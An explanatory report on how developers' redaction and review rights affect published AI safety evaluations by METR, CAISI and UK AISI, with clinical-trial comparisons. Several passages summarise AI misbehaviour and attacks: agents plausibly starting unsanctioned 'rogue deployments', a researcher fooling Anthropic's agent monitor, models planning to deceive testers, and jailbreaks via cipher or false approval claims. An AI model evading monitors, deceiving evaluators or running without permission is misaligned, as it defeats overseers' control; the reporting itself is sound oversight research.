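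OpenAI answered that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there was a process for getting statements from the company about things the assessors had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it included some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

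### When the trade secret is also the risk

Nearly all of these terms let the developer protect confidential information while the evaluator keeps its conclusions. This works well when the two are separate, as with a customer's name in a log file. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the two can overlap, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

Suppose the invented model completed 6 of 10 attacks because its developer had found a cheap new way to train models on hacking exercises. For someone worried about risk, the method is the most important fact in the report, since other companies may soon discover it and their models may improve just as quickly. But the developer spent millions finding the method and has a commercial reason to keep it secret. If it is removed, the report still gives the score but no longer gives readers the reason to expect higher scores soon.

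The extracts of GPT-5's reasoning that METR left out raise a similar problem. Such extracts can show whether a model planned to deceive its testers, but a competitor with enough of them could use them as training material. Facts about training can also matter to a safety judgement. METR was partly reassured about GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had chosen not to train the model's written reasoning to look good, since such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. If OpenAI had treated that choice as a trade secret, METR could have said it was reassured but not given one of its main reasons.

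METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest documented case. METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed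 estimates.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up the research would be commercially damaging and show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

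This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's profits, so it deserves to be taken seriously. If the danger is that AI development moves too fast, publishing instructions for speeding it up would add to the danger. But commercial interest and public safety were both reasons for the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which one decided a doubtful case. How much detail a rival would need also matters. A broad statement that most of the gain came from, say, automated experiments would probably help readers more than competitors, while the settings of those experiments would probably help competitors more. Only people who have seen the evidence can judge where to draw that line, and they all work for the developer or the evaluator.

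The contracts settle such disagreements in different ways. Under the approval clause that OpenAI published in 2025, OpenAI decides. In METR's arrangement with Anthropic, Anthropic decided what to remove and METR decided whether to tell readers about it. Apollo's terms describe OpenAI as "requesting" redactions, which suggests that Apollo can argue against them. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include a procedure for resolving disputes.

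Reviewers less often check whether a developer's claim of secrecy is justified. In its updated review of Anthropic's February report, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out its internal evidence, though it tried to mark where its own conclusions drew on non-public material.

A developer's right to redact does not necessarily prevent criticism. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under the same terms as its acceleration assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove evidence for that disagreement but did not stop METR from expressing it.

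### What carries over to a government tester

OpenAI's 2025 post listed its work with CAISI and UK AISI separately from these third-party assessments, so the contract excerpts are not evidence of what either government signed. Some of the private evaluators' experience should still apply to government testing, because it comes from the nature of the work.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and relevant to risk. If a government tester learns why a model is good at hacking, the developer will ask it to leave that out, for the same reasons it would ask METR to. The definition of confidential information matters just as much in a government agreement. If CAISI's memoranda define it as broadly as OpenAI does, CAISI's own scores for models without safeguards may stay confidential even after launch. The tone of findings is also likely to change gradually wherever testers and developers talk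 every week and expect to work together again.

Government officials can usually share a finding with colleagues even if a company blocks its publication. UK AISI, for example, showed the Prime Minister its December results a day early. An unpublished government finding can therefore still influence policy, though it does nothing for customers or outside scientists. A nonprofit's blocked finding, by contrast, may never reach anyone with the power to act on it. The agreements might also restrict sharing within government, but a government has strong reasons to refuse such a term, since informing itself is one of the main purposes of testing.

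A nonprofit's duties to a developer come mostly from their contract, and the nonprofit can negotiate for the right to describe its redactions, as METR did. Government testers also have duties that no agreement can cancel, such as CAISI's and UK AISI's obligations under freedom of information law. A METR researcher who reveals a trade secret risks a lawsuit and the loss of future access, while a CAISI scientist who does so also risks prison.

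Governments have more bargaining power with developers than nonprofits do, though not necessarily over drafts. In June 2026 the US government used export controls against Anthropic, which no private evaluator could do. A developer might hesitate to block a report from a government with that power. But officials could also use it to get better access, or to settle a dispute privately without publishing anything.

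A private evaluator can usually publish a note on its own independence if its contract allows it. A government scientist may need permission from the department as well as the developer, so if a passage is missing from an official report, either could have removed it. Readers could tell which only if the report marked each redaction and named who asked for it. A congressional committee could also ask CAISI for an unedited draft, because the exemptions in the US Freedom of Information Act do not entitle an agency to withhold information from Congress.

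## Which findings have been published, and who decided?

Governments have published only a small part of their findings from testing frontier models. Institutes released some results in their own reports, and companies described others. In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop issuing its reports.

The table lists the main results published up to early December 2026. "None known" means that no public source describes a role for the developer, though it may have had one.

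| Date | Model or product | Publisher | Developer's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five models under colour names | UK institute | None known |
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | US and UK institutes | Supplied the model; received the findings before release |
| December 2024 | o1 | US and UK institutes | Supplied the model; received the findings before release |
| September 2025 | Safeguards and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic | The two companies | Repaired the flaws and wrote the accounts |
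| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | CAISI | None known |
| December 2025 | Chinese model scored for censorship | CAISI | None known |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | Supplied the model |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Supplied the model; updated its safeguards afterwards |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | None known |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | None known; CAISI also used the company's own scores |
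| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | None known |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | Supplied the models; responded publicly |

### From colour names to named models

The UK institute published its first technical results in May 2024, covering five publicly available models it had tested the month before and referred to by colours, such as Red and Green. Several models answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral training. Several also solved hacking exercises meant for secondary-school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair also said that even basic jailbreaks got past the models' safeguards.

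The code names protected the companies more than the public. Readers learned that all five models had weak safeguards but couldn't tell which company's were weakest, and no company had to answer for its score. The institute may have used code names to draw attention to the general level of risk, or to keep the companies' goodwill while it was still arranging access to unreleased models. Commercial secrecy doesn't explain the choice, because anyone could already use all five models.

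The chair also said that the institute had tested a frontier model before deployment, as the Chancellor had announced in the Budget, and promised to "share more in due course". The chair did not name the model or its developer, and the institute doesn't appear to have published the results since.

The two joint reports of late 2024 were much more open. The institutes named the model tested and compared its scores with those of named competitors. They also ran separate tests and published both sets of results. In the o1 report, the model solved 45% of the US institute's 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. It solved 36% of the British institute's apprentice-level tasks, against 46% for the best comparison model. A company summarising these tests could have quoted only the American figures, but readers of the full report can see that o1's lead depended on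 the choice of tasks.

The report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet said that publicly known jailbreaks tried by the US institute got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, a finding Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. The institutes added that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. That is fair context, but it is also what a developer might ask for in a review. No public source shows who suggested it.

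The o1 report covered hacking, biology and software development, but not safeguards. The institutes may have run out of time, or OpenAI may not have wanted its safeguards tested. It is also unknown whether either company had to consent to publication.

### When the company tells the story

CAISI doesn't appear to have published another full report on an American model after December 2024. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic instead described what government testers had found in their products. The AI Security Institute published only a short notice that referred readers to the companies' websites for details.

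OpenAI described the two agent flaws found in its work with NIST. It said the attack worked about half the time and engineers fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic listed the kinds of tricks that had beaten its filters, such as writing requests in cipher or falsely claiming a person had already approved them. Neither company gave enough detail for a reader to repeat the attacks.

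The companies chose which flaws to describe. In both accounts, the government found a problem and the company fixed it, which makes the company look responsible. If the testers also found a flaw that nobody could fix, neither company had any reason to mention it. The institutes could have reported any such flaws themselves but don't seem to have done so.

Government findings also appear in companies' system cards. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, but none that CAISI had found.

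Transformer, a news site about AI policy, took this as evidence that UK AISI was better than CAISI at finding vulnerabilities. That may be right, since UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. But a system card contains only what the company decides to include, and CAISI may have found flaws that were classified, that the company had not yet fixed, or that UK AISI had also found. Two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as before.

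According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government used export controls to take it off the market in June. Its reporting suggests that the test results had little influence on that decision. Nobody has published the results, so outsiders can't judge whether they deserved more weight.

Private partners also publish results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI and published in October 2026. The questions cover knowledge that could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question.

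Scale, rather than the government, published these scores. They give the public useful information, but Scale has long sold training data to AI developers, so it has commercial relationships with the companies whose models it tests.

### The UK institute's named reports of 2026

In 2026, UK AISI published results for several American models by name. In April it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. One test, "The Last Ones", simulated a company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

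The institute's later reports, on GPT-5.5's safeguards and on the two Astra models in the harder Zero Energy network, also named the models.

These reports show that testers who depend on a company for access can still publish alarming findings about its products. They are weaker evidence that testers can publish findings a company dislikes. A high score on a hacking test is a warning, but it also shows that the model is very capable, which companies advertise. Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as unusually good at finding software weaknesses. UK AISI's report supported this claim, so Anthropic had little reason to object.

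A broken safeguard is a better test of whether unfavorable findings get published, because it is a failure of the product. UK AISI reported one in GPT-5.5 and named the model, though it had withheld the names when it reported similar failures in 2024. The institute also said it could not verify OpenAI's later fix, a detail the company would probably have preferred to leave out. The institute may have become more confident as it grew, or the companies may have got used to such reports by 2026.

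### Reports on Chinese models

CAISI has published more about Chinese models than about American ones. No public source shows an agreement between CAISI and any Chinese developer. CAISI doesn't normally need one, because companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai release open-weight models, which it can run itself.

The series began on 30 September 2025 with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared several DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks and concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that CAISI had hidden in the material they were reading. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist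 Party.

CAISI expanded the censorship test for another evaluation that December. The score in NIST (2025) was the average percentage of party talking points that a model agreed with. The set of questions had changed, so readers can't compare the new scores directly with those in the September report.

In May 2026 NIST published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it estimated was about eight months behind the leading American models. It based this estimate on nine benchmarks in five fields, including hacking and mathematics, and named the American models it used for comparison. NIST also found that V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in the comparison, on five of the seven benchmarks that measured cost.

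Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July and published its findings on 17 July. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models, but it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. The full 21-page report (NIST 2026) also used Z.ai's own test scores and gave the company's revenue and stock-market value.

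CAISI worked with UK AISI on the next report, about Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and published it on 23 July, a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of "The Last Ones", and finished all 32 in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. In a second test, on 41 real weaknesses in the engine that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. CAISI and UK AISI called the results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model had allowed only a selected set of tests.

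### Why the two groups of reports differ

The o1 and DeepSeek announcements differ in tone. The 2024 summary on o1 was headlined "Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model", while the headline on DeepSeek included "Shortcomings and Risks". The DeepSeek announcement also quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI measured the price, popularity and political censorship of DeepSeek's models, none of which the institutes had measured for o1 or Claude.

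The milder reports on American models have several possible explanations besides softening by the companies that made them. One is that the 2024 reports came out under President Biden and all the reports on Chinese models under President Trump. A politician's remark in a press release also shows little about how the testers wrote their findings, and the technical findings on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include points in the developers' favour.

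National policy also explains a good deal. In a letter discussed below, Representative Ro Khanna quoted a passage of the AI Action Plan that directs CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and, "as appropriate", publish the results. CAISI's list of duties includes looking for security flaws, hidden behaviour and foreign influence in "adversaries'" systems. It also includes assessing the abilities of American systems, but not looking for hidden behaviour in them. With these instructions, CAISI would publish more critical reports about China even if no American company had ever seen a draft.

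Open weights also make publication easier. A report on DeepSeek reveals no commercial secret that a competitor couldn't find by downloading the model, and DeepSeek can't punish the testers by refusing them access to the next one. Outsiders can repeat the tests, so mistakes have a reasonable chance of being found even though DeepSeek had no known opportunity to correct them.

The Kimi K3 report allows a closer comparison because it covers both Chinese and American models, with the same testers and under the same two governments. It names the Chinese models, but its text refers to the leading American ones only as a group, "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Open weights alone can't explain this difference, because Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3's weights when the report came out, though it planned to do so four days later.

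Two explanations fit better. The testers ran the closed American models with safeguards disabled, which requires the developers' cooperation, and their agreements with the developers may limit what they can publish about those versions. Or officials may not have wanted to tell attackers which product was the most useful, though UK AISI had already published Mythos Preview's result on the same network by name, which weakens this explanation. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the agreements.

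The Chinese developers are also not known to have had a chance to point out errors. Kimi K3's overall cyber score was based on a single benchmark, so its margin of error was wider than the other models'. Moonshot might have had useful comments on that or on the hosting problem. NIST updated the page on 12 August without explaining what had changed.

CAISI doesn't appear to have published a full report on an American open-weight model, which would help to separate these causes. If such a report resembled the one on DeepSeek, openness would probably matter most, whereas a report like the one on o1 would make the developer's nationality or its relationship with CAISI look more important.

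### The June 2026 halt

A week after President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. According to the Hindustan Times reprint, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. People familiar with the matter said the halt was to last while the government implemented the order. CAISI could continue testing models and sharing its results inside government.

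The same people said that White House officials had also instructed CAISI, while the order was still being prepared, to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. This explains why the page disappeared, but not why officials objected to it.

No official appears to have publicly explained the halt. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that many agencies were helping to carry out the president's AI agenda and that the administration was working closely together. She also praised Cairncross but did not mention publication in the remarks the Journal quoted.

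Some officials interpreted the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over model testing. They were upset because they thought the order had told a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. Security may also have been a reason, because the order created a secret threshold for hacking ability and a series of public CAISI scores might have helped outsiders estimate it. That concern would apply much more to cyber results than to a finding about political censorship, for example.

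None of the reporting suggests that an American developer asked for the halt. OpenAI had been telling officials that CAISI was important and that they should preserve its power, and it publicly called for the centre to have more money and responsibilities. This doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the government to publish reports about its models, since a company can value a competent government tester, particularly one that gives it private feedback, without wanting the results made public. But the most sweeping known restriction on CAISI's publishing came from the White House.

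Members of Congress from both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June, arguing that open findings help future researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), made the request sound firmer than it was. In the letter, Budd asked the officials to allow publication "to the extent possible".

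On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick, among other questions, for the specific justification for blocking the reports. Khanna also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, despite the instruction in the AI Action Plan. He wanted answers by 1 September, but no reply from the Commerce Department seems to be public.

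Both letters relied mainly on competition with China. Budd praised CAISI's work with American companies but cited no finding about an American product that the public should see. The administration could therefore satisfy much of this criticism by publishing more about Chinese models.

*Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, the longer version of the Associated Press's November story published by Independent en Español, includes a broader objection from Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. He said the administration was treating decisions about model safety as national security matters that call for secrecy, and that this pushed aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He thought officials should explain such decisions to the public. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, questioned what role government testing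 still had if companies were also setting up their own evaluations and hiring outside assessors.

### Has publication resumed?

CAISI has resumed publishing some assessments, but apparently only of Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report appeared on 17 July, a little over five weeks after the Journal's story, and the Kimi K3 report followed six days later. Both included hacking results, so the halt can't have been a lasting ban on publishing any findings about cyber abilities. Officials may have lifted it for Chinese models, or it may never have covered them. The White House has not announced a change or an exemption.

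No CAISI report on an American model seems to have appeared since the halt. If the halt was meant only to give agencies time to implement the order, it should have become unnecessary in early August, when the White House declared its testing framework final.

In November the Associated Press wrote in the ABC News version of its story that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". The July reports show that this was too broad, unless it meant that nothing had appeared lately. A 24 November copy of the centre's home page weakly supports the narrower reading, because the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the only item under its news heading. But the page also omitted the later Kimi K3 report, so it may have omitted others.

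The centre still publishes work on methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" here means how much more a person can achieve with an AI model's help than without it. A public guide like this helps other testers and lets outsiders judge how CAISSI would measure uplift, but it doesn't tell them what the centre found when it tested a particular company's model.

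### More than 40 evaluations

CAISI's May 2026 total of more than 40 evaluations is hard to interpret. CAISI gave the total just after mentioning tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", so it may include all three. It is also unclear what CAISI counts as one evaluation. If it counts a biology test and a hacking test of the same model separately, it may have examined far fewer than 40 models.

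By that date five reports on particular models appear to have been public: the two joint reports of 2024 and three on Chinese models, from September 2025, December 2025 and May 2026. NIST's list of the centre's posts up to May also contains guidance, research agreements and workshop findings, which aren't test reports. If the 40 include the Chinese evaluations, CAISI had published fewer than one in eight. If they include only tests under its agreements with developers, it had published two, or fewer than one in twenty. The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in September 2025 would add a few partial results.

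Developers' objections may explain some of this gap, but there are also innocent reasons. Some of the models had not been released, and some of the work may be classified. Reports also take time to write, and the Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Lack of staff can't be the whole explanation, because CAISI published its 21-page report on GLM-5.2 nine days after finishing the tests, the same month its director resigned.

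## Does review before publication change what testers say?

Companies can often influence what testers publish, but it is much harder to show how often they do. The best evidence comes from private AI evaluators and from clinical trials, where researchers have spent decades studying drug companies' rights over publications.

### Four ways review could change a finding

A developer with a *veto*, or approval right, can stop a finding from appearing, and readers may never learn that it existed. Anthropic had a veto when METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The veto may still have affected what METR chose to write in the first place,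 though nothing in its account suggests this.

With *selective correction*, a developer points out only the errors that make its model look bad.

A tester who needs access next time may also hold back, choosing a milder word or dropping a doubtful criticism before the developer has read the draft. Even a complete record of the developer's comments would not show these changes. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has an incentive to hold back in this way. In October it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. That is a normal way to build trust with a new partner, but it means that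 Anthropic is assessing SecureBio during SecureBio's review of its work. There is no evidence that SecureBio has softened its review.

Other researchers worry about retaliation. More than 200 people signed an open letter asking for fully independent assessments, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from penalties by technology companies, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian news report. The letter shows that the fear is common, but it doesn't show that companies have punished anyone.

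Finally, some unflattering tests are never run, because a developer can refuse access, narrow the scope or withhold the version that would do worst. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing and what becomes public. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in the subject, and they describe the problem without measuring it. OpenAI has proposed that companies and assessors agree on scope and access before testing, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. This would prevent arguments later, but a company could also use the negotiation to exclude an awkward test.

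METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, all about models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three reports without company involvement were all about Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. CAISI's reports divide in a similar way. METR has no White House instructions to study China, so the similarity suggests that access explains part of the pattern in both groups' work. METR's list doesn't show which evaluations it proposed and a company refused.

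### Selective correction in numbers

In a hypothetical test, a model completes 6 of 10 simulated attacks, but a router fault caused one success and a server crash caused one failure. The published success rate depends on which of these two faulty runs the testers remove.

| Runs removed | Successes | Runs counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Both faulty runs | 5 | 8 | 62.5% |
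| Only the faulty success | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Only the faulty failure | 6 | 9 | 67% |

If the developer reports only the router fault, the testers publish 56% instead of the draft's 60%. This correction moves the figure from 2.5 points below the rate for the sound runs to about 7 points below it.

Running more tests would not solve this. If the testers had 100 runs with 60 successes, and 10 successes and 10 failures were faulty, a full correction would again give 62.5% (50 of 80), while removing only the faulty successes would give 56% (50 of 90). The larger sample would make the testers more confident in the wrong figure. The testers could reduce the error by checking the failures themselves. If they found 5 of the 10 faulty failures, they would report 50 of 85, or 59%, which removes about half the error.

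The bias can also raise the rate. A company that advertises its model's skill at finding software weaknesses might report the crash and ignore the router fault, which gives a rate of 67%. Whether the bias raises or lowers the rate depends on what the company wants customers and officials to believe about that ability.

Review by a self-interested developer can still improve a result when most of the testers' mistakes skew it in the same direction. If three of the six successes were faulty and all four failures were sound, the correct rate would be 3 of 7, or 43%. The draft's 60% would be 17 points too high, and the developer would have a strong incentive to report all three mistakes.

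The effect of review depends partly on which mistakes testers usually make. Testers who run out of time, for example, may not draw out a model's full abilities and so underestimate it. A developer that wants a low score has no reason to point this out. In a short test, underestimation may be the most important error, and developer review is unlikely to correct it.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

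The best-documented AI case is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026. METR studied the risk that AI agents working inside AI companies will intentionally cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents.

METR wrote a private report for each company based on its tests and analysis. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but they "had no editorial control" and could not make METR reword its conclusions.

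The companies could also leave the exercise without announcing it. Suppose five companies joined a study of how many of 100 staged attacks their monitoring systems caught, and the results were 90, 85, 80, 75 and 40. If the company that caught 40 left silently, the published average would be 82.5 instead of 74, and every figure in the report would be correct. METR's report doesn't use an average like this, and there is no evidence that a company left, but readers couldn't tell if one had.

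METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarised the published conclusions, which were not especially comforting to the companies. AI agents at the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But the agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made stopping it a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

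The companies' power over evidence didn't keep every unflattering fact from being published. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. METR named Anthropic when it described this. It added that the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find the same attack very hard.

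METR has nevertheless acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgements. METR and Redwood Research made a similar admission about their report on the Hugging Face attack. These admissions are the most direct evidence of self-restraint by an AI tester, because they come from the people who exercised it. They probably understate the effect, because researchers can remember deciding to drop a sentence but are less likely to notice that they worded one more gently from the start.

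METR's *Progress Report* called the project "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date". It also said that broad analysis and deep access had allowed METR to state the limits of the risk without the caveats that its earlier projects had needed. This describes how much evidence METR saw, but it doesn't show that a tester who didn't need the companies' goodwill would have written the same report. METR was also addressing its own supporters and had reason to present the work as a success.

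A developer's control over which evidence is published can affect readers even when it doesn't change the tester's conclusions. In its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. An honest tester will still reach the right conclusion from clear evidence, even if readers can't check it, but when the evidence is ambiguous, redaction also prevents readers from reaching a different conclusion from the same facts.

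Limits on access can weaken a finding too. In May, METR concluded that companies could probably monitor their models by reading the models' reasoning. This conclusion relied partly on information about how the models were built, which showed that the companies' most capable models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, but model architecture remained off limits, Reuters reported. Anthropic could still confirm the one fact METR needs. If it didn't, METR would have weaker support for the same judgement about a future model, even though Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings.

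### Evidence from clinical trials

Drug companies often pay for trials of their own products and hire university doctors to run them. The contract may let the company see the manuscript before publication or block its publication. Pre-deployment testing is similar in that the developer has a stake in the result and may have rights over the text.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) draws on trial plans that researchers had submitted to six research ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. The committees had approved the plans between January 2000 and November 2003. They gave the study team full access to the plans without asking the companies' permission, so companies with bad practices couldn't keep themselves out of the study. Two people independently read each journal article, and nobody read both the plan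 and the article for the same trial.

The team found 647 trials with industry involvement, and the plans for 456 of them mentioned an agreement about publishing the results. In 393 of these (86%), the company had the right to disapprove or at least review manuscripts. Only 39 plans put no constraints on the researchers, and 25 of those were for trials that the researchers had sponsored themselves with some help from industry. The remaining 24 of the 456 plans referred to separate documents that the team couldn't see.

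Readers of the articles seldom learned of these rights. Of the 240 published trials where the company had the right to review or disapprove, 177 (74%) had articles that didn't mention any agreement. In another 18, the researchers' statement suggested that they had been free to publish, although the plan showed otherwise. If this holds for AI testing, a report's failure to mention developer review is no reason to think that none took place.

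Kasenda and colleagues also found that 67% of the 388 articles had at least one company employee as a co-author. Even among the 37 articles whose authors said they had unrestricted publication rights, 14 had one. A company can review a draft through an employee who is helping to write it, even without a formal right of review.

The study can't show whether any of this changed what the researchers published. They weren't asked whether companies had used their rights, so the study could not estimate how often agreements altered the text, delayed it or stopped publication. It was meant to separate a right to disapprove from a right to review and comment, the distinction that matters most for AI testing, but the wording in the plans was so ambiguous that the two were merged. The trials are also old, and journals have since demanded more disclosure.

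In the study, 61% of the trials where the company could review or disapprove publication had led to a full journal article by April 2013, compared with 72% of the trials without constraints. One would expect this difference if companies sometimes blocked publication, but it could easily be due to chance because only 39 trials had no constraints. Many of those 39 were also the researchers' own projects, which differ in other ways.

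Kasenda and colleagues compared their results with two earlier studies. Gøtzsche and colleagues examined 88 industry trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994–95 and 2004, and found that the sponsor could have prevented publication in half of them. Mello and colleagues surveyed American medical schools in 2004, and about 85% of the 107 that took part said they would not approve a contract that let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. This suggests institutions can refuse such terms when they have a policy, although a stated policy is weaker evidence than a signed contract.

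A larger body of research compares trials that companies paid for with trials they didn't. The best known summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), from Cochrane, which pools medical evidence. It included 75 papers on studies of drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a conclusion favourable to the sponsor. The conclusions of industry-sponsored studies also agreed less often with their own results, although only six papers had data on this.

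That last result is the most relevant to developer review because it concerns how authors describe their data. But a sponsor has far more power than a reviewer, since it can choose which drug to compare its product with, at what dose and for how long, and may analyse the results itself. The Cochrane review found no difference on most standard measures of bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, so the extra favourable results probably come from something these measures miss. It can't show how much of the excess comes from sponsors reviewing drafts and how much from study design. A developer that only comments on a draft would presumably have a smaller effect than a sponsor.

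*Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) surveyed lead academic authors from 200 industry-funded trials in leading medical journals. Only 80 replied, and most of them thought the collaboration had been beneficial. Nine reported disagreements with the company, mostly over the design or reporting of the trial, and three said the company had delayed publication. These numbers suggest that open conflict is uncommon. However, besides the low response rate, the survey covered only trials that had reached a leading journal, so it missed any that a company had blocked. Researchers who want more industry funding also have a reason not to complain.

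*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 antidepressant studies in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration with what journals later published. The agency considered 38 of the studies positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published as negative. About 94% of the published studies appeared positive, compared with 51% of the studies in the agency's files.

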